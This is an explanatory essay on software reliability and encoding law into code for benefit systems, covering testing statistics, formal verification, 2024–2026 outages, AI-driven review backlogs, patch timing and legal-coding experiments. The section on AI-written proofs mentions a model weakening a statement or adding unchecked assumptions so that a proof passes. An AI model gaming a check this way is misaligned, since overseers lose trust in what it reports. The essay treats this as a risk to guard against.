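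Adams concluded that once a program had been in use for a long time, the typical customer should install fixes for most of the remaining bugs only when those bugs caused trouble. Installing every fix in advance would prevent few problems, and some of the fixes would contain new mistakes.

That advice does not apply to security flaws, because an attacker searches for the rare bug that an ordinary user would meet only by chance, and can then trigger it every day. A flaw that would have taken 5,000 years to cause an accident may therefore need fixing within a week.

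### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a tester checks n cases and finds no mistakes. If the program's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, the tester finds the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees 3,000 cases without a failure can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. To claim fewer than one wrong decision in a million, the tester needs about three million cases without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one case fails.

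The rule also assumes that the cases are representative, that somebody knows the right answer to each and that the program stays the same. All three are hard to achieve:

- A sample that includes nobody paid every four weeks cannot reveal Marta's problem, however large it is.
- If an official needs half an hour to work out the right answer, three million cases would take more than 800 working years. Comparing the program's answers with old decisions is much cheaper, but it misses any mistake that the old system also made.
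- After a change, the earlier tests are evidence about a program that no longer exists. Some of that evidence still counts if the change was small, but small changes can have large effects.

The British flight-plan program had processed more than 15 million plans before one caused it to stop. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only failure rates above 1 in 5 million. A program failing at that rate would stop about every nine months at the usual 800 plans an hour.

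Testing is an impractical way to confirm very high reliability. By the rule of three, even a thousand computers working in parallel would need more than three centuries of failure-free testing to confirm Butler and Finelli's target of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a program has run for a certain time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. They found that other evidence, such as good development methods and experience with earlier products, was also too weak to establish such high reliability.

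A public office can avoid the problem by promising less. About 30,000 representative cases are enough to support a promise of fewer than one error in 10,000. An office that decides a million claims a year could still make about 100 wrong decisions at that rate, so it needs a good appeals process.

### Proving that a program follows its specification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. For example, a benefit program might be required never to refuse someone while paying an otherwise identical person with a higher income. Suppose the program pays if and only if income is below 1,000 euros. Anyone it pays has an income below 1,000 euros, so a person with a lower income is also below the limit and gets paid. This proof covers every pair of incomes, whereas testing a million pairs would leave others unchecked.

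Proofs about real software are far too long to check by hand, so engineers use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. The best-known software verified this way is seL4, a kernel, which is the central part of an operating system and controls what other programs may do. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification permits. The proof also ruled out whole classes of failure, such as crashes and writes to the wrong part of memory.

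While proving that the C code matched a more detailed version of the specification, the team found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16 of them. The 160 bugs amount to more than 18 per 1,000 lines, far more than Coverity's scans found in Linux. Many were typing errors, or places where someone had changed the specification but forgotten to update all the code.

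Proving the kernel correct took about 11 person-years, or about 20 including the tools and methods the team had to develop. Writing it had taken only about two. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, a million lines would take about 1,260 person-years, and probably more because the parts of a large program interact in many more ways. But an agency could feasibly prove the few hundred lines that decide eligibility.

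For the proof, the team also assumed that the hardware worked, that the compiler translated the C code correctly, and that the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level code were right. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some types of processor. No proof of this kind can show that the specification is what the law requires, so a verified benefit program could still refuse Marta.

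### Where verified systems still fail

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) tested how much these assumptions matter. It examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers and whose developers had proved the central parts correct. The study found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results.

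Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement.

The study covered only three research prototypes, so it can't show how common such bugs are in finished products. It does suggest that an agency buying a verified eligibility program should concentrate its testing budget on the code that reads the employer's wage file, stores the claim and sends the payment.

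### Proofs written by AI

Writing a proof is slow, expert work, and language models can now do part of it. *AutoVerus* (Yang et al., 2024) used them to write proofs for 150 small Rust programs and succeeded with more than 90%. Models have improved a lot since then, so they can probably do better on small programs in 2026. But success on small programs is weak evidence of how they would do on a whole benefit system, where someone must first write down exactly what thousands of connected parts should do.

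Writing proofs is an unusually safe task to give a model, because the proof assistant rejects any step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the model's judgement. A model may try a thousand bad proofs before it finds a good one, but the failed attempts use only computer time. Models could also make proofs easier to maintain, which matters because a change in the law can break a proof that took months to write.

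The model might prove the wrong thing, either by weakening the statement until the proof goes through or by adding an assumption that nobody has checked. Most proof assistants can list the assumptions behind a proof, and an expert should read that list along with the final statement. An agency can leave 200,000 lines of model-written proof unread, but people have to read and understand the specification.

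### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike is a US security company whose software monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file describing a new kind of attack to look for. Within minutes, Windows computers around the world began crashing. Microsoft estimated that the crashes affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but these included machines in hospitals, airports, banks and emergency call centres.

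CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a new file that required the software to examine 21 pieces of information when the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, it read a part of memory it should not have accessed. Because the software ran inside the Windows kernel, this error crashed the whole computer. Earlier files and the tests had accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software had never needed to read it. The automatic check that should have rejected the new file also had a bug.

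CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this helped only computers that had not yet crashed. The others crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

Many CrowdStrike customers had chosen to install new versions of the program only after others had tried them. That did not protect them from the faulty file, because the company treated it as data and sent it to everyone at once. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and gives customers more control over when they arrive. An agency that delays program updates should still ask which other files its suppliers can change without notice, because tax rates, lists of suspicious addresses and the instructions for a language model can change what a system does as much as new code can.

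### Three outages in November 2026

In the same week as the US ground stop, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had serious outages.

Microsoft's outage began on 12 November and left most affected users without email for almost 24 hours. According to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), some British hospitals cancelled operations and went back to paper records, and the outage also disrupted courts in Singapore and the system Japanese civil servants use for daily work.

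The cause was a bug in a fix that Microsoft had begun to install in July on its gateway servers, which pass traffic between users and its services. The bug could make a server freeze under heavy load. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge, said Microsoft had released the fix in stages over several weeks without seeing a problem, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The load tests missed the bug because they used older machines with fewer processor cores, and the bug was worse on newer ones.

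Then, while about 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, the Teams messaging service switched from another gateway to the one that handled email. Microsoft keeps two different gateways so that services can move between them in an emergency, but this move helped to cause the outage. When the first servers froze, their traffic went to the remaining servers and overloaded those too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80% of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours. The barriers meant to keep the failure within one group of servers did not work.

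JPMorgan has said much less about its outage. On 16 November some customers could not use their cards, and payments to and from other banks slowed down. The bank blamed a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems" and said it had no evidence of a cyberattack, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports 'software bug' is disrupting transactions*. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites a Fox Business report that an FBI official traced the trouble to software the bank had released earlier that day.

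The next day, the NSA lost the internal network its staff use to share classified information. It called the outage "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important work continued, as Los Angeles Times' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026) reports. It also told most staff to stay away from its campus that night, according to a recording described in The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued*.

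### Whether AI was behind them

The systems may have broken because AI had found so many security flaws that organisations were installing patches too quickly. This theory is more plausible than some people's suspicion that AI agents had broken them. Microsoft's monthly update for November 2026 fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

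| Outage | What the operator has confirmed | What others say about AI or patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | A bug in a fix from July, extra traffic and missing capacity. It rules out AI as the cause. | Some commentators include it in the rush to patch |
| JPMorgan, 16 November | A software bug | Unnamed sources say that Wall Street executives blamed patches |
| NSA, 17 November | A fault during scheduled maintenance | The director of national intelligence blames a patch for flaws that AI helped to find |

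The evidence is strongest for the NSA. In October, AI had helped researchers find two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October the NSA and two other agencies told organisations to install the patches immediately or take their systems offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later said that some systems had not come back up after patching and "that is what has happened at the NSA today", according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA's statement is compatible with this, because the scheduled maintenance could have included the patch. But the outage came almost four weeks after the warning, so lack of time to test can't be the whole explanation.

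The claim that AI-driven patches caused outages at JPMorgan rests on anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a Washington Sun report in which three sources say that Wall Street executives and the NSA gave Congress this explanation. The bank has confirmed only a bug. Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) relays the same report, but the headline overstates what the sources said. They blamed people's attempts to fix flaws and did not claim that an AI system had caused the outages.

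The theory fits Microsoft least well. Its July fix had been running for more than three months, so the November patches did not introduce the bug. Microsoft has not said what the fix was for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, so it could have been a response to a security flaw. Even then, Microsoft hardly rushed the fix, since it released it over several weeks.

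T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* that so many failures in one week are unlikely to be a coincidence and suggest a shared supplier, update or dependency. He does not say how many large outages happen in a normal week, which readers would need to know to judge his claim. Journalists were also looking for more outages after the first two, and one at Apple's music service might otherwise have attracted little attention. In each account, someone had changed a working system, but that is a fairly ordinary thing for outages to have in common.

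### Code that nobody has time to review

Most software teams ask a second programmer to read a proposed change, called a pull request, before adding it to the main program. AI has made pull requests much easier to write, but people still need time to read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technical chief told its engineers to double their output with AI. The company reached this target in the tenth month, but its reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received a substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and approvals without comment roughly doubled.

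If these figures cover the same period, reviewers did more work than before, but the number of pull requests without a proper human review roughly quadrupled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, reviewers properly reviewed 39. By the end there were 310, and they properly reviewed about 65. The number without a proper human review therefore rose from 61 to about 245.

So far, code quality at the company has not collapsed. Developers did not withdraw a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick repair. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many bugs. The faulty fix behind Microsoft's outage, for example, would have looked like a success for three months. The company they studied was also unusually favourable to AI and had no limits on spending, so its gain in output is probably near the upper end of what others can expect.

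*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Pull requests with traceable AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to receive a human review. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on these changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure for changes without traceable AI use was 46%, so human-written code was getting less attention too. Reviewers could also have commented less because the code was better, or because programmers had already used AI to fix the obvious mistakes.

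Many companies respond by using AI for the reviews. This did not seem to remove the problem for the developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), who often had to check whether the AI's comments were valid. An AI reviewer may also miss the same bugs as the model that wrote the code.

An agency can set a limit before the backlog builds up. If its reviewers can properly read 200 changes a week, it can accept 200 and let the rest wait. It could also approve changes to page layouts automatically but require two people to read any change to eligibility, payments or access. The contract should specify which changes a person must read, because a supplier paid by the feature has little reason to slow down.

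### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, a few users get the new version first, so that a serious bug affects only them. A plan for the benefit office might look like this:

| Stage | Who gets the new version | How long | What it is good at finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nobody. It processes every claim, but the old version decides. | 2 weeks | Unexpected changes in decisions |
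| Staff | Employees with test claims | 1 day | Crashes, broken screens |
| First offices | 1% of claimants | 1 week | Problems with real files and equipment |
| Larger group | 20% of claimants | Until after a payday | Problems under heavy load |
| Everyone | All claimants | Old version stays ready for 3 months | Rare problems |

Testing a new version on a small group of claimants is a good way to find crashes but a poor way to find rare mistakes. Suppose the office receives 4,000 claims per working day and a bug affects 1 in 10,000. A group of 1% of claimants makes about 200 claims in a week, so the bug has only a 2% chance of appearing. A two-week shadow run covers 40,000 claims and has a 98% chance of including it, but someone still has to notice it among the intended differences between the old and new versions.

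A shadow run is also fairer than a staged release, in which two people with the same income could get different answers on the same day because their offices use different versions. Different versions may be acceptable for a new screen design, but they are hard to defend for a change in who qualifies. If the law changes on 1 January, everyone needs the new rule that day, so the office should finish the shadow run in December.

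Microsoft's July fix passed through its stages because the dangerous combination of traffic and missing capacity did not occur during those weeks. A longer wait might not have helped, since the fix then ran for three months without trouble. Tests on the newest machines under very heavy load might have revealed the problem. Microsoft now plans to divide its gateway capacity into smaller, separate zones, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). This would limit the damage from bugs that testing misses.

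The software that manages the stages can also fail. In September 2020, Microsoft meant to send an update for its login service to a test group with no customers. A bug in the release system sent it to every group at once, and the system then could not undo the release (ZDNet, *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*). In the Americas, only 17% of login attempts succeeded for most of the outage, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020). The release system therefore belongs on the dependency map, and staff need a way to restore the old version without it.

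### Going back to the old version

Rollback means replacing a faulty version with the previous one. It is usually quick if staff notice the fault within an hour, but it can be very slow after three months because other changes may depend on the faulty one. Microsoft's ordinary rollback tools could not quickly reverse its July fix. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the correction, restart it again and put it back, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). At first, the waiting traffic overwhelmed the returning servers and they froze again.

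Old code may also be unable to read new data. If the new version stores each wage with its payment date and the old one expects a monthly total, the office can't go back without converting every claim. A common precaution is to make the change in two steps. The new version writes both forms for the first month, and the programmers remove the old form only when nobody expects to go back.

Rolling back the software does not undo letters already sent or payments already made. If the faulty version refused 3,000 people's claims, those claims stay refused after the office restores the old version. The office should record which version made each decision, so that it can find the affected claims, decide them again and write to the claimants.

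### When to rush a security patch

Staged release is harder for security patches, because attackers can use the flaw while the office is testing. Publishing a patch also makes systems that don't yet have it less safe, because attackers can learn from the patch. The Los Angeles Times reports that Google has warned of attackers using AI systems to compare software updates with earlier versions, work out which flaw the update fixes and build an attack without human help.

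Observer points out that nobody can weigh the two risks precisely. But a rough calculation is often enough. Suppose that three days of testing would reduce the chance that a patch stops the benefit system from 5% to 1%. An outage would cost 2 million euros and a break-in 50 million. Testing then saves 4% of 2 million, or 80,000 euros on average. If q is the chance of a break-in per day, waiting three days costs:

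3 × q × 50 million = 150 million × q

The two are equal when q is about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,900 per day. If attackers are already using the flaw against public websites, the daily risk to the office's own website may be 1%. Waiting would then cost about 1.5 million euros, and the office should patch at once. For a computer that outsiders cannot reach, the daily risk may be 1 in 100,000, so waiting would cost only 1,500 euros and testing is better. The office needs to know only whether the risk is above or below the threshold. If an outage would do far more damage, as it would for an emergency phone line, the threshold is higher and testing is the better choice in more cases.

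A written rule saves the staff from having this argument at night:

| Situation | What to do | Risk of acting quickly | Risk of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using the flaw and can reach the system | Block the vulnerable function if possible. Patch one copy, watch it for an hour, then patch the rest the same day. | The patch stops the service | A break-in within hours |
| Attackers can reach the system, but nobody has reported attacks | Test for up to three days, and stop waiting if attacks begin | An avoidable outage | Someone builds an attack from the patch |
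| Outsiders cannot reach the system | Use the next normal staged release | A large outage for little benefit | An insider, or an attacker already inside, uses the flaw |

The Los Angeles Times reports that the NSA's network is isolated from the public internet, so under this rule it would normally belong in the last row. The agency may have had reasons to treat it as more urgent, such as fear of an insider.

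Staff should always leave one working copy on the old version until the new one has carried a full load. The old version is still vulnerable, so they should keep that copy off the network until they need it. If they patch both copies in the same hour, a bad patch becomes a common-cause failure and leaves the office with no backup.

The October advice to take unpatched systems offline is safe for a website that publishes press releases, but shutting down a benefit system causes a certain outage to avoid a possible break-in. The office should do it only if it can pay people another way, and one official should have the authority to decide. Observer describes companies where the security team wants every flaw closed, business managers want their projects finished and nobody is responsible for both. The staff who install the patches then have to guess which matters more.

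## Checking the choices programmers make when law becomes code

A program proven to match its specification will still apply the wrong rule if the specification is wrong. Someone has to write that specification from a law, and laws rarely contain every detail a computer needs. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, points out that computers can't reason about law by themselves, so the programmer must capture both its letter and its intent.

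### The choices in one sentence of law

Suppose parliament creates Marta's benefit with this sentence: "A person whose monthly income is below 1,000 euros shall receive 200 euros a month from the date of application, unless a partner who lives with them can support them." It looks like an afternoon's work for a programmer, who first has to settle at least these questions:

| Words in the law | What the programmer must decide | Why it matters |
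|---|---|---|
| "monthly income" | Wages that arrive in the calendar month, or a yearly average? | Marta fails the first test in a month with two paydays |
| "below 1,000 euros" | Round to whole euros before comparing? | 999.60 euros becomes 1,000, and the claim fails |
| "from the date of application" | The day she sends the form, or the day she supplies the last document? | A late payslip could cost her several weeks' money |
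| "lives with them" | Does a partner who works abroad during the week count? | The law doesn't define the words |
| "can support them" | How much must the partner earn? | The law gives no figure |
| "unless" | Does the exception apply if the partner's income is missing from the data? | Missing data leads to payment on one reading and refusal on the other |

Even if each question had only two possible answers, a programmer could write 64 different programs from this sentence. A proof could show that each program follows its own specification.

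Some of these choices involve a lot of money. Suppose a million people claim the benefit and 40,000 of them have the same wages and pay cycle as Marta. The calendar-month reading costs each of them one payment a year, or 8 million euros in total. If claimants' incomes are spread evenly up to the limit, rounding to whole euros excludes about 500 people at any time, which saves the state 1.2 million euros a year. The programmer who makes these choices probably has no authority over the budget and may not notice making them.

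*When logic lays down the law* (2018) uses a road transport regulation to show that even rules meant for automatic enforcement can be ambiguous.

### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

In 2013, Lisa Shay and three colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit, to test whether even a seemingly clear law leaves room for interpretation. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers, third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets. They received the recorded speeds of a Toyota Prius on a real commute and realistic speed limits for the route.

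The researchers told one group to apply the letter of the law and another to apply its intent. A third group received a written specification checked by a computer scientist and an attorney, along with a spoken briefing about it.

*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, describes programs written to issue speeding tickets. For the same hour-long drive, they issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The number depended largely on how the programmers counted offences. If a sensor takes a reading every second, ten minutes slightly above the limit can be one offence or 600. The programmers also had to decide whether a longer offence was more serious. On hilly stretches the car went over the limit even when the cruise control was set at the limit, so a program with no tolerance would punish a driver who was trying to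 obey.

The researchers gave the groups different instructions, so the full range overstates how much programmers disagree when they have the same ones. The programmers also had no legal training. But the experiment is good evidence that a precise number in a law does not produce a precise program.

A program that applies the law literally may not be neutral. Some of the students who followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would, because officers usually let drivers go 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. Practical Ethics asks whether legislators create strict offences partly because they expect, or even hope, that the police won't catch everyone. If so, a program that catches everyone changes the law in practice.

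After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. The researchers concluded that someone with real rule-making authority needs to decide such details, and they warned against leaving the coding of laws to outside contractors.

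### Three encodings of a copyright act

People with legal training can also encode the same law differently. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to encode sections of the Australian Copyright Act. In the first week, all three separately encoded the same exceptions to copyright, such as copying for research or parody. Before the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on names for the key legal terms in a different set of sections, then encoded those sections separately.

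Witt and colleagues measured how many terms and rules each pair of coders had in common. They then tidied the code, for instance by standardizing tenses and spelling conventions, and measured again.

| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

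The meeting seems to have helped, although the comparison is rough because the coders worked on different sections in the two weeks. Three people are also too few to show how much other coders would differ.

Programs with a low score may still reach the same decisions. In *ICAIL 2021*, the blogger gauntlet173 made this objection to an earlier presentation of the study. One coder may write "if A or B, then C" as one rule and another as two, and the programs will behave identically. Similarly, one of the coders used a single term for "research or study" where another used eight narrower ones. gauntlet173 argues that the researchers should have given everyone the same intended interpretation and then tested whether each program followed it.

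Some of the differences, however, seem to be about the law. The Act lists five matters to consider when deciding whether copying for research or study is fair, and it uses the word "shall", but one coder did not mark them as obligations. In the rules that Witt and colleagues print for this provision, only one coder includes all five. The other two leave out how substantial the copied part was, although they may have covered it elsewhere. A program that ignores this could treat copying a page and copying most of a book as equally fair.

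### Adding a lawyer to the team

A common recommendation is to have lawyers and programmers work together. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a short passage of US bankruptcy law that lists debts people must still pay after bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, child support and student loans. A court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a tool that tells users whether the passage applies to them.

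The tool had to consider each debt separately, which no court disputes. Only two of the fifteen tools did so correctly, one from each kind of team. Some tools stopped as soon as a user reported child support, so a user who also had a student loan would not learn that a court might cancel it. Several teams believed that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One success among six teams is too similar to one among nine to show whether the law students helped, but having one on the team did not guarantee a correct result.

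The law students usually understood the passage, but much of their understanding did not reach the code. They wrote lists of questions or drew flowcharts that did not always specify what should happen after each answer, so the programmers guessed. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

The teams also handled "undue hardship" in ways that often hurt debtors. None of the teams without a lawyer recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six of them asked users whether it applied to them, and two borrowed a definition from disability law. All six mixed teams saw the ambiguity, but five resolved it with strict interpretations that made the courts' tests more definite. This suggests that turning a law into code can make it stricter. A rule that requires a fixed number of payments is easier to code than a test of whether someone has made a good-faith effort to repay, but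 it will exclude people whom a judge would have helped.

The participants were students who had a few hours and no project manager, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to large professional projects. But the participants did not notice their mistakes, and more time alone might not solve that problem.

### Wrong rules in Colorado and Australia

Colorado's benefits system made similar mistakes with real claimants, as the law professor Danielle Citron described in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Programmers had put rules into the system that differed from the law, and the system produced hundreds of thousands of incorrect benefit calculations. Escher and colleagues repeat her example of a question that asked food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in no law or administrative guidance.

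A reviewer could have caught that question without reading any code, by asking which section of the law each question on the screen came from. Citron was concerned more broadly that programmers were in effect making new policy without the public notice and consultation that US agencies normally need for a new rule.

In Australia, the specification itself was unlawful. From 2015, the government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to look for welfare overpayments. Entitlements legally depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the system often had only a yearly total from the tax office, so it divided that total by 26.

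Suppose a man earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. The system divides his yearly income of 26,000 dollars equally across 26 fortnights, which assigns him 1,000 dollars even in fortnights when he earned nothing. It then treats him as having under-reported his income and owing money. Proving that the program divides correctly would not help him, because it does.

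The government raised hundreds of thousands of wrong debts. In 2019 it conceded in one case that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt, and Witt and colleagues report that a separate class action later ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. Averaging gives Marta a fair result because her wages are steady and only the paydays move. In Australia it was wrong because people's wages changed during the year and the law required the agency to take this into account. A reviewer therefore needs to know which law a method of calculation will implement before approving it.

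Accounts differ on why this happened. Witt and colleagues describe the legal errors as inadvertent. Escher and colleagues cite research finding that the developers could have followed standards from lawyers and state officials but chose an efficient design that saved the government money. If the second account is right, someone with legal expertise needed the power to stop the launch, because better communication between lawyers and programmers would not have been enough.

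### Choices that cannot be neutral

Some choices have no neutral answer even when the law is clear and the data are accurate. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in 2017 for tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. The same mathematics applies when a benefit office uses a program to flag claims for fraud investigation.

Four quantities describe how the program treats a group of claimants:

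- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that has committed fraud.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claimants who have committed fraud.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of fraudsters the program misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of honest claimants it flags.

In a group of N people there are p × N fraudsters, and the program flags (1 − FNR) × p × N of them. There are (1 − p) × N honest people, and it flags FPR × (1 − p) × N of them. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of honest people to fraudsters among those flagged is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore:

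FPR × (1 − p) × N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × p × N

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × N gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

So if two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ, unless the program never flags an honest person or never catches a fraudster. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, and each group has 1,000 people:

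| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudsters the program flags | 400 | 160 |
| Honest people | 500 | 800 |
| Honest people the program flags | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A flagged person is equally likely to be a fraudster in either group, and a fraudster is equally likely to be caught in either. But an honest person in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

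The office can make the false positive rates equal only by giving up something else. It could lower group A's rate to 0.05 and keep PPV at 0.8, but the program would then catch only 100 of the 500 fraudsters in group A. Raising group B's rate to 0.20 would be easy but perverse, because the office would investigate another 120 honest people and half of the flags in group B would be wrong.

A more accurate program reduces the conflict but does not eliminate it. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates would be 0.05 and 0.0125, so the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than 4.

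The identity also applies to human investigators, who face the same trade-off but rarely calculate it. The base rates are also less reliable than they look. If inspectors have spent years checking group A more closely, the records will show more fraud there even if the two groups are equally honest. Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, warn that decisions about what to measure often contain policy judgments, which seem objective once they are part of an algorithm. Somebody has to choose which equality to give up, and a programmer who sets a threshold without discussing it makes that choice for the public.

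### Can a specification be free of its designers' preferences?

A supplier may claim that its program is neutral because it only implements the law. To confirm this, an auditor would need a neutral specification to compare the program with. But whoever wrote that specification would also have to decide what to do with 999.60 euros, and whether a partner who is away all week lives at home. The auditor would then need another specification to check those choices.

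The text of the law cannot serve as this reference, because it leaves those questions open. Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter quoted by the research project COHUBICOL, wants coded legislation to be traceable to the original and to add no assumptions about procedures or implementation. That works for a published guide to a statute, which can leave a difficult phrase for the reader to interpret, but a program that must pay Marta on Friday needs a rounding rule.

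Witt and colleagues argue that in Australia only the courts can conclusively decide what a law means, so an encoding is always one subjective interpretation. gauntlet173 objects that officials apply laws every day before any court has interpreted them, and that an interpretation nobody disputes is authoritative enough. This view is more practical for an agency, which can't wait years for a judgment. But a lack of objections is weak evidence of agreement when the public can't see the rule. Marta won't dispute the calendar-month reading if the only reason given in her letter is that her income is too high. There is also no "code court" to rule on whether an implementation is correct, as Albiston and colleagues point out.

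An auditor can still rule out particular preferences, for instance by testing the same claims under different surnames or by confirming that the program never reads the postcode. Neither check would detect a rule that looks reasonable but favours some claimants. If the office accepts only printed payslips as proof of income, cleaners who are paid in cash will have more trouble proving their income than office workers, even though the program treats every payslip alike.

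An agency can show whose preferences a specification contains, although nobody can show that it contains none. For each choice, the agency can record the interpretation, the reason and the person who approved it, and check that this person had the authority to approve it.

| Choice | Interpretation | Who should approve it | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period for income | Average over a year | Minister, by regulation | 900 euros every four weeks: pay |
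| Rounding | None before the comparison | Head of the benefit office | 999.60 euros: pay |
| Partner's income missing | Pay provisionally and ask | Minister, by regulation | Empty field: pay, send a letter |
| Fraud flags | Equal false positive rates | Parliament | Compare the groups every quarter |

Who should approve a choice depends on each country's constitution, and approval does not make the choice lawful. Even if a minister had signed every line of Robodebt's specification, the debts would still have been invalid. But a record of the approval lets people ask the right person why they approved the rule, and it gives a court something specific to examine.

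### Human officials interpret too

Defenders of automation can reply that human officials make the same choices less visibly. A clerk deciding whether a partner "lives with" Marta may rely on habit, or on what a colleague said years ago. Nobody writes a specification for the clerk, and two clerks in the same office may disagree. Coding the law at least forces someone to notice that there is a choice to make.

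This is a good argument for writing the choices down, which agencies could do without automating anything, but a weaker one for letting a program make the final decision. Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor on Shay's team, told Ars Technica that the law gives officials "wiggle room" after the fact, whereas the designers of an automated system must predict every circumstance beforehand. A clerk who meets an unforeseen case, such as a partner who has just gone to prison, can stop and ask a supervisor, but a program can do so only if its designers included a way to refer cases to a person.

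### Coding in pairs and languages built for law

Only one mixed team in Escher and colleagues' experiment got the structure right, and it provides the most useful evidence on how lawyers and programmers should work together. The law student asked what each file in the program did and eventually wrote the instructions as "if" and "else" statements that the programmer could follow directly. The programmer asked how courts had treated real debtors. Both kept checking that they had understood each other. One team is not much evidence, but its method addresses the mistakes the other teams made.

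An agency could have a lawyer and a programmer work through the law together, one section at a time. The lawyer reads the section aloud, the programmer encodes it, and the lawyer explains the code back in plain words. They write down every question the text doesn't answer. The lawyer should also write the test cases and watch them run.

A suitable programming language can make these choices easier to check. Merigoux and his colleagues designed Catala, a language for turning statutes into programs. A Catala file puts the code for each section of a law directly below that section's text, so a lawyer can check one against the other. When parliament amends a section, the programmer can find the corresponding code easily.

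Catala also lets programmers write exceptions the way legislators do. A law often states a general rule in one section and an exception many pages later. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer usually has to merge the two into one condition that resembles neither section. In Catala, the programmer writes "pay if income is below 1,000 euros" and adds the exception for a supporting partner separately. If two exceptions apply and contradict each other, the program reports a conflict instead of silently choosing one.

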